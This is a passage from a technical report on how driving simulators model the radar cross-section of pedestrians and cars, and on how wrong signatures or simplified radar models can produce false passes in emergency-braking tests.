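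The two defaults, −20 dBsm and 10 dBsm, differ by a factor of 1,000. If a radar has a 90% chance of detecting a 0 dBsm object at 100 m, it has the same chance of detecting a −20 dBsm pedestrian at 32 m and a 10 dBsm pedestrian at 178 m. The 10 dBsm default is more dangerous because it makes the simulated pedestrian easier to detect than a real one, so an inadequate system can pass the test. The −20 dBsm default is more likely to make a good system fail.

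### One value per class

The simplest signature is a single radar cross-section for all objects of a class, using an average from a measurement or a textbook. For an adult, −8 dBsm is a reasonable choice because it lies within the range measured in Karlsruhe and not far below the averages from the Joint Research Centre's data.

A single number can't show that a person's RCS changes when they turn, or that a child's is lower than an adult's. The app's default classes include only one for pedestrians, so a child gets the adult's signature unless the author changes it. Changing the actor's height doesn't change its RCS, because the two are separate fields. Cars also differ from one another. In a dissertation on radar simulation, Elster (2024) found that the vehicle model had a large influence on the RCS, while other factors, such as the sensor's mounting height, had little.

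Basic shapes fit this scheme worst because their RCS varies so much between shapes. None of the app's six classes covers spheres or cones, so the user has to create a custom class and choose its RCS. If the user puts all the shapes in one class, they share a single signature, as in SMIRK.

### A table of angles

A table can store a separate RCS for each direction. In a MathWorks profile, each row represents an elevation angle and each column an azimuth angle. The documentation pages for the profile function and the radar model wrongly assign azimuth angles to rows, while the page for the actor function correctly assigns them to columns. If a table has as many rows as columns, the software can't detect from the table's size that someone has swapped them.

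The radar usually sees an object from an angle that isn't in the table, so the software has to interpolate. MathWorks' *value* documents linear interpolation for a more general signature object from the same company, and the driving radar model presumably works the same way. For an azimuth $\varphi$ between two columns $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ with the entries $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the result is

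$$\sigma(\varphi) = \sigma_1 + \frac{\varphi - \varphi_1}{\varphi_2 - \varphi_1}\,(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)$$

Suppose the table for a person contains the four averages from the Joint Research Centre's data: −5.5 dBsm from the front, −5.0 from the left, −2.2 from behind and −3.9 from the right. For a radar behind and to the left of the person, halfway between two columns, interpolation gives −3.6 dBsm. The default table has only four entries, one for each combination of the smallest and largest angles. All four are 10 dBsm, so every interpolated value is also 10 dBsm.

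The entries are in decibels, and interpolating decibels gives a different result from interpolating square metres. Halfway between 10 dBsm and −10 dBsm, the formula gives 0 dBsm, or 1 m². The average of the same two areas, 10 m² and 0.1 m², is 5.05 m², or 7 dBsm.

Interpolation also erases any detail finer than the table's spacing. One example in the MathWorks documentation stores an ellipsoid's radar signature in one-degree steps, which takes 65,341 values. That spacing is still too coarse for the front face of a metal cube 1 m wide. In the far-field formula, the face's echo vanishes 0.11 degrees from head-on, but a table with one-degree steps gives about 54 dBsm there because it draws a straight line from the peak at zero degrees to the next entry.

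If the radar's viewing angle lies outside the table, the general signature object returns minus infinity in dBsm, which means no echo. An object measured only from the front would therefore be invisible from behind. Moving a table between tools can also cause errors. Azimuth runs from 0 to 360 degrees in the table for Unreal scenes, but from −180 to 180 in a profile's default table. If zero means the front in both, copying the values without shifting them swaps front and back.

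MathWorks' *rcsSignature* page describes further options for the general signature object. The table can have a third dimension for frequency and can include polarisation, the direction in which the wave's electric field oscillates. The software can also vary the RCS randomly around the table's value using Swerling models. Swerling 1 represents an object made of many similar scatterers, and its RCS is more than 10 dB below the mean in about one sample in ten. Swerling 3 represents an object with one dominant scatterer and several small ones, so deep drops are rarer.

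However, tables of this kind do not contain the positions and velocities of individual body parts. A person with one arm raised would need a separate table, and a walking person would need a new one for every phase of the stride.

### Scattering centres on a moving skeleton

If the catalogue stores scattering centres attached to a moving skeleton, the signature's change with viewing angle and its micro-Doppler both follow from the movement. MathWorks demonstrates this principle with four cylinders at the corners of a square. Each cylinder reflects equally in all horizontal directions, but the combined echo has peaks and gaps at different viewing angles because the individual echoes arrive with different phases.

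MathWorks' *backscatterPedestrian* describes a ready-made pedestrian model with 16 body segments. Users can set the person's height, walking speed, starting position and heading, along with the radar frequency and the signal's propagation speed, but not build, clothing or the strength of the echo. The segments include the feet, hips, shoulders, neck and head, but none is named "torso", the part that contributed most to the echo in the Karlsruhe measurements. The walking speed in metres per second can be at most 1.4 times the height in metres, so a child 1.2 m tall can't move faster than about 6 km/h.

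Other skeleton models take their movements from motion capture. Sneh, Tewari and colleagues (2026) modelled a pedestrian this way in *Performance Analysis of Millimeter Wave Radar Waveforms for Integrated Sensing and Communication*, using 27 points, one for each ellipsoidal body part. The pedestrian's average RCS was 0 dBsm, a value that appears to come from earlier work. They also simulated a car made of 6,905 metal plates, with an average RCS of 10 dBsm.

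The average radar cross-section of Sneh and colleagues' pedestrian equals the maximum that the Karlsruhe team measured from any direction, and it is 8 dB above the value MathWorks suggests. A radar would therefore detect this pedestrian from 1.6 times as far away as one with the MathWorks value. The absolute value probably mattered little for Sneh and colleagues' purpose, because they were comparing waveforms at 60 GHz and every waveform had to detect the same pedestrian, but it would matter in a braking test.

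The points of a skeleton also have no surface, so unless the model includes additional rules, an arm behind the torso reflects as strongly as one in front of it, and a coat or backpack does not change the signature.

### A surface mesh with materials

In the most detailed scheme, the catalogue stores the object's surface as a mesh of small triangles and assigns electromagnetic properties, such as permittivity and conductivity, to each part. It contains no RCS values. Instead, the sensor model sends rays at the mesh and calculates the echo, so viewing angle, distance and hidden parts of the object can all affect the result.

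In NVIDIA's simulation platform Omniverse, each surface has a "non-visual" material, separate from its visible colour and texture, that determines how it reflects radar. NVIDIA's *Omniverse Radar Extension* warns that wrong or missing material data can change which objects the radar detects. The effects of such a mistake are harder to predict than those of forgetting to set an RCS in the MathWorks tools, where users can look up the default.

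Data sheets usually don't provide all the values this scheme needs. NVIDIA recommends calibrating the materials, along with several tuning factors, against measured echo strengths or detection probabilities. A mesh therefore doesn't replace measurements of real objects. The mesh also has to include details only millimetres deep, such as the folds of a jacket, which a video-game mesh may replace with a flat texture.

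In CarMaker, the choice of sensor model determines whether a pedestrian needs material data. The most detailed radar model traces rays, and their reflection depends on the material, according to a presentation by the developer, IPG Automotive. The ideal sensors only pass on the true state of the scene, according to IPG Automotive's *How do I choose the correct sensor model for my specific application?* The same pedestrian can therefore need no radar data with these sensors.

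### Simulators that use only geometry

CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has a built-in radar that uses no material data. According to CARLA's code documentation, the radar is based on ray casting, which means it sends out straight lines and calculates the relative velocity wherever one hits something. Srivastava, Li and colleagues criticise this radar for ignoring how echoes depend on material, and they propose a replacement called C-Shenron. *A Realistic Radar Simulation Framework for CARLA*, another version of their paper, also mentions that the built-in radar gives wrong speeds for moving vehicles.

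The radar documented in IAMAI Simulations' *Radar sensor overview* reports an RCS, but calculates it from the size of the smallest sphere that would enclose the object's mesh. Material has no effect, so a foam figure, a person and a metal statue of the same size would all have the same RCS. A person's RCS may increase if they stretch out both arms.

| Simulator | What determines the echo's strength | What the author has to provide |
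|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in radar | No material-dependent echo | 3D shape |
| IAMAI Simulations | Size of the enclosing sphere | 3D shape |
| MathWorks, box-shaped actors | RCS table in the profile | RCS values, otherwise 10 dBsm |
| MathWorks, Unreal scenes | RCS table for the object type | RCS values, otherwise −20 dBsm |
| CarMaker, ray-tracing radar | Shape and material | 3D shape and material data |
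| NVIDIA Omniverse | Shape and material | 3D shape, material data and calibration |

### Exchanging signatures between simulators

ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, publishes OpenSCENARIO, a format that lets different simulators run the same scenario. In ASAM's *Class Pedestrian*, a pedestrian's catalogue entry must have a name, a mass in kilograms and a category, and can include a 3D model and a role such as police officer. None of these specifies how the pedestrian reflects radar. Unless a team transfers the radar signature separately, the pedestrian gets whatever signature the receiving simulator assigns.

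Another ASAM standard, the Open Simulation Interface, defines messages between simulators, sensor models and driving functions. ASAM's *osi3::RadarSpecificObjectData Struct Reference* (2022) lists one optional field in the radar-specific part of the message for a detected object, the RCS in decibels relative to one square metre. A receiving program can tell from this field how strong an echo was, but not whether the value came from a measurement, a ray tracer or a default.

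For mesh-based simulation, ASAM has developed OpenMATERIAL 3D, which links the surfaces of a 3D model to files that list physical properties such as permittivity and conductivity. NVIDIA refers users to its own public specification for non-visual materials. Shared formats like these could save developers from re-entering the properties of the same jacket or bumper for every simulator. They don't ensure that the values are right, and a wrong permittivity in a shared library would affect every simulator that loads it.

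### Why a wrong signature is hard to notice

A simulated pedestrian of 10 dBsm looks exactly like one of −8 dBsm, so a wrong value is harder to notice than a missing arm. In the MathWorks app, appearance and signature are separate settings. An actor of the pedestrian class can appear in the 3D display as a man, a woman, a cyclist, a barrier or a plain box. If a user reduces a pedestrian's height to that of a child, the display still shows it at its original size unless it appears as a barrier or a box.

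An object's size is a poor guide to its radar cross-section (RCS), so intuition doesn't help with the numbers. To judge a pedestrian's signature, one has to know which values are normal at the radar's frequency, how they change with viewing angle, and whether a published figure is an average or a peak. Measuring the signature takes special equipment, and the results can still vary between sessions, as they did for Rossman and colleagues.

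A scenario author without this knowledge can still find values that someone forgot to set. The author can print the profiles before a test and look for a pedestrian with 10 or −20 dBsm, or drive the simulated car toward a pedestrian and then a parked car and compare the distances at which the radar first detects them. If the distances are nearly the same, the pedestrian probably has the car's signature. Neither check reveals smaller errors, such as a value of −8 dBsm that should have been −3 dBsm.

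## What do simplified radar models leave out?

A pedestrian's catalogue entry determines how strong the echo is, but the radar sensor model determines whether that echo becomes a detection. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 30 m ahead, from in front of a parked car. At first the parked car hides most of the person's body. A moment later the pedestrian is in full view but still right next to the parked car, whose echo is 63 times stronger at the typical values from MathWorks (−8 dBsm for the pedestrian and 10 dBsm for the car).

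A radar with twelve channels can't separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them by direction, because at 30 m it only distinguishes objects at least 5 m apart sideways. Speed helps little, since the car is stationary and a pedestrian crossing at right angles hardly moves towards or away from the radar. Distance may not separate them either, because a car reflects from several points along its length, and one of them may be as far from the radar as the pedestrian.

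A radar can miss the pedestrian even if their echo has a cell of its own, because the detection threshold can be too high. Suppose a CFAR detector sets its threshold at 10 times the average of 56 neighbouring cells, and one of those cells contains the parked car's echo, which is 63 times as strong as the pedestrian's. The average is then at least 63/56, or about 1.1, times the pedestrian's echo, and the threshold is at least 11 times that echo. The radar misses the pedestrian however low the noise is, an effect called masking. Detectors that rank the neighbouring cells instead of averaging them are less prone to it.

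### Measurements on an airfield

In *Measurements revealing Challenges in Radar Sensor Modeling for Virtual Validation*, Holder, Rosenberger and colleagues (2018) used real vehicles on an airfield in Griesheim, Germany, to measure three effects that are easy to observe but difficult to model.

The first effect was multipath propagation, in which the signal bounces off other surfaces. A car with a radar followed two others in the same lane at about 60 km/h. The nearer one, 30 m ahead, hid the farther one, 60 m ahead, but the radar still detected the hidden car. The reported RCS dropped from 18.5 dBsm for a visible car to 10.6 dBsm for a hidden one, a factor of six. The number of reflection points varied randomly, up to six for a visible car and up to four for a hidden one. The team didn't test this with people, but if a hidden pedestrian also lost 8 dB, their RCS would be −16 dBsm and the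 detection range would shrink by more than a third.

In the second experiment, they parked several vehicles and a trailer as close together as possible on an arc and drove a 77 GHz radar towards them. Its 2 GHz bandwidth could separate echoes from distances 7.5 cm apart, but this didn't help with vehicles that were equally far away. At 10.8 m from the arc, two vehicles appeared as separate peaks of about equal strength. At 14.6 m and 17.2 m, only one object remained because the trailer's strong echo obscured the others.

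In the third experiment, on aspect angle, a driver 15 m ahead of the radar repeatedly changed lanes and returned at 30 km/h. The car had an RCS of 14.5 dBsm on a straight course. During the lane changes, the RCS deviated so much from this value that the team plotted the differences on a scale from −20 to +5 dB. Repetitions of the same manoeuvre gave clearly different values, with no obvious trend.

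According to Holder and colleagues, calculating such a value from the car's shape would require a surface model accurate to within 0.1 mm, to keep the phase of the wave accurate to 10 degrees. The requirement is closer to 0.05 mm, because the wave travels to the surface and back, which doubles any error in depth. A simulator may be able to reproduce how widely the RCS varies, but is unlikely to reproduce its value at a given moment.

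### Ideal models

An ideal model outputs the exact positions and speeds of all objects within the sensor's range and field of view. Some versions also check whether anything blocks the straight line from the sensor to each object.

A generic radar model based on geometry takes little computation. In *A Novel Approach for Simulation of Automotive Radar Sensors*, Magosi and Eichberger (2023) built a radar model from modules that users can switch on one by one. With only the first module on, which they class as a generic model of this kind, the model ran about 5.4 times faster than real time.

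Without the line-of-sight check, an ideal model reports the pedestrian while the parked car still hides them completely. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) shows the same error for lidar. It compared a "perfect detection" model with a real lidar detector, and the perfect model reported nearly all surrounding vehicles, even when other vehicles hid them. In a braking test, this error gives the software extra time to react and can cause a false pass.

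If an ideal radar model checks visibility along a single line to the centre of a pedestrian's body, the pedestrian appears all at once. A real radar receives a growing echo as the pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle. Someone who takes up 0.5 m in the direction of travel and walks at 1.4 m/s needs 0.36 seconds to emerge, and the approaching car covers 5 m in that time.

### Statistical models

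A statistical model calculates how likely the radar is to detect an object and then draws a random number. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020) describes the core of the method, in which the RCS depends only on the aspect angle. With the usual additions, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Look up the object's RCS for the current aspect angle.
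2. Calculate the signal-to-noise ratio with the radar equation.
3. Convert this ratio into a probability of detection, and use a random number to decide whether the radar detects the object in this frame.
4. Add random errors to the measured distance, direction and speed.
5. Add a few false detections.

The whole model can fit into a few lines of code. *LEMCA* (2026), a paper on control systems that switch between sensor settings, uses the textbook formula for the probability of detection, but replaces the signal-to-noise ratio with

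$$P = \left(\frac{R_0}{r}\right)^4$$

Here $r$ is the distance and $R_0$ is a reference distance that describes how powerful the radar is. The measurement errors grow with the square of the distance. Each scan contains one false detection on average, and the model returns only the nearest obstacle in each one-degree sector.

This formula has no term for the RCS, so a pedestrian and a lorry at the same distance are equally easy to detect. Multiplying $P$ by the object's RCS relative to a reference value would fix this. Masking is harder to fix because the formula treats each object as if it were alone. For a radar with a 90% chance of detecting an object of 0 dBsm at 100 m, the corrected formula gives the pedestrian at 30 m a chance of more than 99%, with or without a parked car.

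Holder and colleagues recommend dividing the space around the radar into cells of distance, direction and speed. The model reports two objects separately only if at least one free cell lies between them in one of these dimensions. The developer can take the cell sizes from the sensor's data sheet. Such a model would merge the pedestrian with the parked car in many frames, but it also needs a rule for how the merged echo behaves.

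A model that draws new random numbers in every frame can make long runs of missed detections too rare. Suppose the radar has a 65% chance of detecting the pedestrian in each frame and updates every 50 milliseconds. Missing the pedestrian for half a second would take ten misses in a row, which happens about three times in 100,000. A real echo can stay weak for as long as the pedestrian keeps the same angle to the radar, so real misses come in clusters, which are harder for a tracker to bridge. The lidar comparison also included a model that dropped vehicles at random, more often at greater distances. That model sometimes missed nearby vehicles while detecting farther or hidden ones.

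Magosi and Eichberger's full model adds some of the missing physics, including the antenna's directional pattern, the micro-Doppler of rotating wheels and other effects that the team derived from measurements with a Continental radar. It needs no confidential information from the manufacturer and still runs 1.4 times faster than real time. However, the fourth-power law didn't fit the real sensor's output once the team had made its other simplifications, so they replaced it with an exponential decay. Such a curve can match the sensor well for the objects in the recordings, but it changes how a wrong signature affects the detection range. Doubling the RCS would add a fixed number of metres to the range instead of multiplying it by 1.19.

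### Ray casting and ray tracing

*A Realistic Radar Simulator for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues) describes how CARLA's built-in radar uses ray casting. The user chooses a field of view and a number of points, the software casts that many rays in random directions, and every hit becomes a detection. The model includes no noise or signal processing.

In a simplified model that casts rays, the number of detections depends on the size of an object's silhouette. Suppose 1,000 rays cover a field of view 30 degrees wide and 30 degrees high. At 30 m, about three of them hit a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, and about ten hit the back of a car. The car gets about three times as many points as the pedestrian, although its echo would be 63 times as strong on a real radar. In about one frame in thirty, every ray misses the pedestrian by chance, which is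 unrelated to the reasons a real radar misses people.

Ray casting handles partial occlusion in a simple way. If half of the pedestrian is behind the parked car, about half as many rays hit them. But the parked car never masks the visible half, and there are no ghost objects because the rays don't bounce.

Ray tracing follows each ray from surface to surface, calculating how much power each material reflects and in which direction, until the ray leaves the scene or reaches a limit. The software adds up the returning contributions with their delays, and a simulated receiver can process the sum like a real signal. A ray that travels from the radar to a parked car, on to a pedestrian and straight back arrives later than the direct echo. The receiver calculates the distance as half the total path length, so a ghost appears farther away than the real pedestrian.

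Developers have to decide when to stop following a ray. *RadarTwin* (2026), a 77 GHz simulator for indoor scenes, allows four bounces. This was enough to reproduce the share of multipath echoes in real recordings, although the paper notes that rooms with a lot of metal might need more. *A Physics-Informed Digital Twin Framework for Calibrated Sim-to-Real FMCW Radar Occupancy Estimation* (2026) follows each ray until its remaining power falls below a threshold. It simulates animated people in a corridor, so their RCS changes as they walk.

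Holder and colleagues tried to reproduce their hidden car with a ray tracer that sent out 170,000 rays 20 times per second, fast enough for real time. The software recorded no direct hits on the hidden car, but it recorded 1,966 hits when it allowed one bounce and 2,167 when it allowed two. The visible car had more than 40,000 hits in both cases. The simulation reproduced the detection of a hidden object, but not the random variation in the number of reflection points. The number of hits is also a poor measure of RCS, because one ray from a flat metal surface can carry more power than hundreds from a rough one.

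Ray tracing needs the shape and material of everything in the scene, including the guardrail and the road. To produce the same detections as a commercial radar, the simulator must also reproduce that radar's processing steps, which manufacturers usually keep secret.

### C-Shenron

C-Shenron, the radar that Srivastava and colleagues added to CARLA, does not need detailed meshes because it starts from a simulated lidar scan. Bansal, Reddy and Bharadia (2024) developed the underlying method in *SHENRON* for real lidar and camera recordings.

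The software treats each lidar point as a small patch of surface and estimates its orientation from neighbouring points. The object's class, which comes from the camera image or directly from CARLA, determines its material. Fresnel's equations then give the share of power that the patch reflects, based on its permittivity and the angle of the wave. Part of this power behaves as in a mirror, and the rest scatters. For a surface whose height varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_h$, the mirror-like share is

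$$e^{-(4\pi\sigma_h\cos\theta/\lambda)^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the surface. At 77 GHz and head-on, a roughness of 0.1 mm leaves 90% of the reflected power in the mirror direction. At 0.3 mm it is 39%, and at 1 mm almost nothing. The radar receives the mirror-like part only if the ray arrives within two degrees of the perpendicular.

Finally, the software turns each patch's reflection into a delayed copy of the radar's chirp, sums the copies for each antenna, and adds random noise. It then processes the result as a real radar would, so a strong echo can spread into neighbouring directions and hide a weak one. With 86 antennas, the simulated radar can distinguish objects side by side about 0.7 m apart at a range of 30 m. With 16 antennas, the objects must be almost 4 m apart, so the pedestrian merges with the parked car.

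In a test with a car, SHENRON's echo strengths correlated better with real data than those of a commercial ray tracer (0.84 against 0.72). It was also about 1,000 times faster and used a twentieth of the memory. But it considers only direct reflections. Lidar doesn't reach behind the parked car, so a fully hidden pedestrian has no echo, whereas the hidden car on the airfield had one. Ghost objects are also missing. When working from recordings, Bansal and colleagues estimate speed by tracking each labelled object from frame to frame, so an arm gets the same velocity as the torso. In *RLM*, Mishra, Bansal and Bharadia (2025) generated 879,383 radar frames with this type of model and described its modelling of propagation as very accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the missing multipath reflections.

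Srivastava and colleagues tested C-Shenron by training a driving program on its output together with camera images. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, and 100 is perfect. The program scored 79 with four simulated radars and 77 with lidar, a difference within the variation between runs. When the team cut the number of antennas from 86 to 16, the score fell to 54. The near-tie with lidar is weak evidence about real radar, because C-Shenron generates its radar data from lidar data. The drop with fewer antennas is more informative because it shows that angular resolution can affect driving even when the scene stays the same. The added realism requires extra graphics processors, and the simulation has to pause while C-Shenron computes.

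### Solving Maxwell's equations

The most exact approach divides space into small cells rather than tracing rays. It stores the electric and magnetic fields in each cell and updates them step by step with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism. This calculation reproduces reflection, bending around edges and interference, provided the shapes and materials are correct.

These methods need too much memory and computing time to simulate a street. A common rule is to use at least ten cells per wavelength, which means cells no larger than 0.39 mm at 77 GHz. At that size, a street section 40 m long, 10 m wide and 3 m high has 20 trillion cells, and storing six field values per cell takes almost 500 terabytes. Each time step must be shorter than a trillionth of a second, so simulating a signal's trip to a pedestrian 40 m away and back takes about 360,000 steps. A computer that updates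 ten billion cells per second would need 23 years. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) also calls these methods impractical for real-time driving simulation. They are more useful for small problems, such as how a bumper distorts the beam of the radar behind it.

### Models learned from recordings

A learned model learns from recordings how a scene relates to its radar data, so nobody has to enter a radar cross-section or a permittivity. In 2020, *There and Back Again* trained a neural network to turn elevation maps into radar images, alongside a second network trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Bansal and colleagues object that such models had imitated only one type of mechanically rotating radar and were hard to transfer to other types.

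The waveform paper addresses this problem with a simulator called Ctrl-RS. A radar records a point reflector as a blurred spot whose shape depends on the sensor. Ctrl-RS describes this shape with four numbers: one for the spread in distance, one for the spread in velocity, and two for the antenna beam. A neural network takes these numbers and a grid of reflection points and produces the full radar data, with a power value for each combination of distance, direction and velocity. Users can simulate a different radar by changing the four numbers, without retraining the network. Ctrl-RS also simulates noise as randomly placed reflectors, because noise in real data looks like that.

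On RADDet, a set of real road recordings, the network's average error per data point was 0.27, compared with 0.64 for RadSimReal, an earlier simulator. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures the statistical difference between two sets of images and is zero for identical sets, was 1.1, compared with 18.8 for RadSimReal. The network takes 0.04 seconds per frame, while the paper reports five seconds or more for conventional physical simulators.

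These results come from an easy task, however, because the team extracted the reflection points and their strengths from the same real radar data that it then compared with the output. The network only had to reproduce how the sensor blurs the points, not predict how strongly a pedestrian reflects. When the points came from other scenes, the distance to the RADDet data rose to 35.8 with lidar data and 47.1 with camera data, though some of this increase may be due to the different scenes. A complete frame also took longer, 0.64 seconds from lidar and 1.29 seconds from camera images.

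*RadarGen* (Fidler, Ding and colleagues, 2025) generates radar points from camera images alone. Existing neural networks first estimate the distance, class and motion of everything in the images, and the software draws these estimates on a map seen from above. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, then turns random noise into three matching radar maps showing point density, RCS and velocity. A last step converts these maps into individual points. Because the process starts from random noise, the same scene can give different results, as with a real radar.

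The team trained and tested the model on recordings from lorries. About 66% of the labelled objects received at least one radar point, compared with 37% for a simpler network. Only about a quarter of the generated points had a real point nearby with similar RCS and velocity, though even two real measurements of the same scene would differ somewhat. An object detector trained on real radar data scored 0.48 on real points and 0.30 on generated ones. The comparison by object class covers cars, lorries and trailers, so it doesn't show how well the model works for pedestrians.

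RadarGen partly accounts for occlusion. Replacing a car with a larger lorry in the images made the radar points behind it disappear. But RadarGen can also generate points in places the cameras can't see, so behind the parked car it might generate points for a pedestrian who is there or for an object that doesn't exist.

Other models start from labelled boxes or from a recorded drive. *4D-RaDiff* (2025) generates radar points for boxes that specify an object's class, position, size, orientation and velocity. *NeuRadar* reconstructs a recorded scene, and one version also reproduces the randomness of the radar points. *DyRAD* (2026) represents a recorded scene as point reflectors whose strength depends on the viewing direction, and adds the sensor's blur in a separate step. Users can then view the scene from a new position or with a different radar. On real recordings, DyRAD produced detections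 for 90.7% of the objects that the real radar had detected, compared with 26.9% for the best earlier method. However, its full output had a correlation of only 0.27 with the real data, so it places objects much better than it reproduces the details of their echoes.

### What remains difficult

Newer models have made the most progress with separability. C-Shenron, Ctrl-RS and DyRAD all simulate how a real sensor spreads each echo, which ideal and simple statistical models don't. The table shows what each type of model returns for the pedestrian and the parked car.

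| Model | Pedestrian half hidden | Pedestrian in view beside the car | Ghosts and clutter | Moving limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | All or nothing | Always detected | None | None |
| Statistical | Usually all or nothing | Detected as if alone, unless the model uses resolution cells | Random false points, unrelated to the scene | Only if added separately |
| Ray casting in CARLA | Fewer points | Points from both, no masking | None | None |
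| Ray tracing | Weaker echo, plus indirect paths | Masking, if the model includes the receiver | Both, if the surroundings are detailed enough | Yes, with an animated body |
| Maxwell's equations | All effects, but too slow for a street | All effects, but too slow for a street | All effects, but too slow for a street | All effects, but too slow for a street |
| Learned | Depends on the recordings | Depends on the recordings | Imitated, but not always in the right place | Rarely an input |

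Clutter, the unwanted echoes from the road, kerbs and signs, raises the detection threshold near the pedestrian. Randomly scattered false points don't have this effect if the model adds them after the detection step, as LEMCA does.

The way a radar signature depends on aspect angle remains difficult to model. DyRAD learns this dependence from recordings, but it sums the reflectors' power without their phases, so two echoes can never cancel each other. In November 2026, Engert and colleagues still listed multipath propagation, interference, partial occlusion and overlapping echoes as reasons why an object's radar signature can change greatly after a small change in angle or distance.

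Most models for driving scenes leave out limb motion. DyRAD moves all reflectors on an object together, and 4D-RaDiff receives one velocity per box. Sneh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian with moving limbs, but they kept the pedestrian and the car in direct view of the radar and ignored multipath and shadowing. Outside the car industry, SimHumalator generates radar data from recorded human movements, and Vid2Doppler does so from video (*MIMORPHEUS*, 2026). To simulate the pedestrian at the parked car, a model would have to combine limb motion with occlusion by the car, the stronger echo next to the person and reflections from the road.

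## When does a wrong signature change a test result?

A wrong radar cross-section (RCS) changes the distance at which the simulated car first detects a pedestrian. This changes the test result only if the car can stop in time from the detection distance produced by the correct RCS but not from the one produced by the wrong RCS, or vice versa.

The radar equation gives the size of the shift. Suppose $P_{min}$ is the weakest echo that the receiver can pick out of the noise. Setting the received power equal to $P_{min}$ and solving for the distance gives the maximum detection range:

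$$R_{max} = \left(\frac{P_{TX}\,G^2\lambda^2\,RCS}{(4\pi)^3 P_{min}}\right)^{1/4}$$

Apart from the RCS, everything in the formula is a property of the radar, so it cancels when one compares a simulated pedestrian with a real one. For an error of $\Delta$ decibels,

$$\frac{R_{sim}}{R_{real}} = \left(\frac{RCS_{sim}}{RCS_{real}}\right)^{1/4} = 10^{\Delta/40}$$

An error of 8 dB changes the detection range by a factor of 1.58, and one of 10 dB by a factor of 1.78. Errors of 8 dB are easy to make. Sneh and colleagues' value for a pedestrian differs by 8 dB from the one MathWorks suggests.

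Detection range grows with the fourth root of the reflected power only where the echo's power falls with the fourth power of the distance. Close to the flat face of a metal cube, the echo's power falls with the square of the distance, so detection range grows with the square root of the reflected power, and an extra 8 dB multiplies it by 2.5.

### The same error at different speeds

The following case is an illustration with invented numbers. A real radar detects a pedestrian on the road at 35 m. The simulated pedestrian's RCS is 8 dB too high, so the simulated radar detects it at 55 m. Both cars start to brake half a second after detection and decelerate at 8 m/s². From a speed $v$, with delay $t$ and deceleration $a$, they need a distance of

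$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h the cars need 19 m to stop, and both stop in time, the real one with 16 m to spare. At 80 km/h they need 42 m. The simulated car stops 13 m before the pedestrian, but the real car has 7 m too little room and hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h, so the simulator result is a false pass.

At 100 km/h the stopping distance is 62 m and both the simulated and the real car hit the pedestrian, so the verdict is right again. The impact speed is 38 km/h in the simulation and 75 km/h in reality. This difference would not affect a test that only records whether the car stopped, but an injury estimate from the simulated run would be far too low.

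The table repeats the calculation for other errors, always with a real detection distance of 35 m.

| Error in the simulated RCS | Simulated detection distance | Highest speed from which the simulated car stops |
|---|---|---|
| −8 dB | 22 m | 55 km/h |
| −3 dB | 29 m | 65 km/h |
| None | 35 m | 72 km/h |
| +3 dB | 42 m | 80 km/h |
| +8 dB | 55 m | 93 km/h |
| +10 dB | 62 m | 100 km/h |
| +18 dB | 99 m | 129 km/h |

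With an error of 8 dB, the simulation gives a false pass at speeds between 72 and 93 km/h and the correct verdict at all others. US federal rules, as published in the eCFR, require a collision warning for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h, so nearly all of this band lies above the mandatory range. This is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, since the band would start at 59 km/h if the real radar detected the pedestrian at 25 m.

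The band also depends on the road surface. At 50 km/h, the error doesn't change the result on a dry road, but it does on packed snow, where a car may brake at only 3 m/s² and needs 39 m to stop. The simulated car still stops in time, while the real one hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h.

### When the car waits before braking

In the example, the cars brake as soon as they detect the pedestrian. But many braking functions wait until a collision is close, because a driver who has already seen the pedestrian doesn't want the car to intervene. In those systems, braking begins at the detection distance or the trigger distance, whichever is shorter.

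Maschke, Preu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Autonomous Emergency Braking*, simulate such a function. It brakes at up to 3 m/s² once the time to collision (TTC) falls to 1.5 seconds, and at up to 10 m/s² from 0.6 seconds. At 80 km/h, a TTC of 1.5 seconds corresponds to 33 m. A radar that detects the pedestrian at 55 m gains almost nothing over one that detects them at 35 m, because the function doesn't brake until 33 m in either case. Both cars brake too gently and too late, and hit the pedestrian. With this function, the 8 dB error can't affect braking below 84 km/h.

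A parked car can have the same effect as a late trigger. If a pedestrian steps out from behind it 30 m ahead, radars with ranges of 35 m and 55 m can both detect the pedestrian as soon as he or she is in view, provided the parked car's echo doesn't mask the pedestrian's.

Real crashes suggest that this is common. *Automatic Emergency Braking Sensor Configuration Effect on the Detection of U.S. Pedestrians* (Haus, Sherony and Gabler, 2021) reconstructed US crashes from scene diagrams and replayed them with different sensors. Varying the sensor's range from 20 to 100 m had a negligible effect on how many pedestrians it could detect. Widening its field of view from 10 to 90 degrees on each side raised the estimated share of pedestrians it could detect from 58% to as much as 99%.

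This is good evidence against worrying about range in every scenario, but it doesn't show that range is unimportant for braking. A pedestrian whom the sensor first detects at 15 m counts as detected even if the car is going too fast to stop. Haus and colleagues also found that a longer range kept pedestrians in view for longer, and at 80 km/h this extra time accounts for the difference between the two cars in the example.

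An RCS error can also matter at lower speeds when the target is near the edge of the field of view than when it is straight ahead. Antenna gain falls towards the edge, and it is squared in the radar equation. Where the gain is 6 dB lower, the echo is 12 dB weaker and the detection range is halved. A pedestrian whom the radar would detect at 35 m straight ahead has to come within 18 m there.

In *Design, Implementation, and Evaluation of Radar Sensor Models in a Virtual Environment*, Carlback and Mjöberg (2023) illustrate how much the centre and edges of a radar's field of view differ. They used Volvo Cars recordings of a robot carrying a child dummy around in front of a radar. They divided the field of view into segments, calculated how often the radar had detected the dummy in each, and added these probabilities to Volvo's ideal radar model. They then simulated a child walking towards a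 stationary car at 5 km/h.

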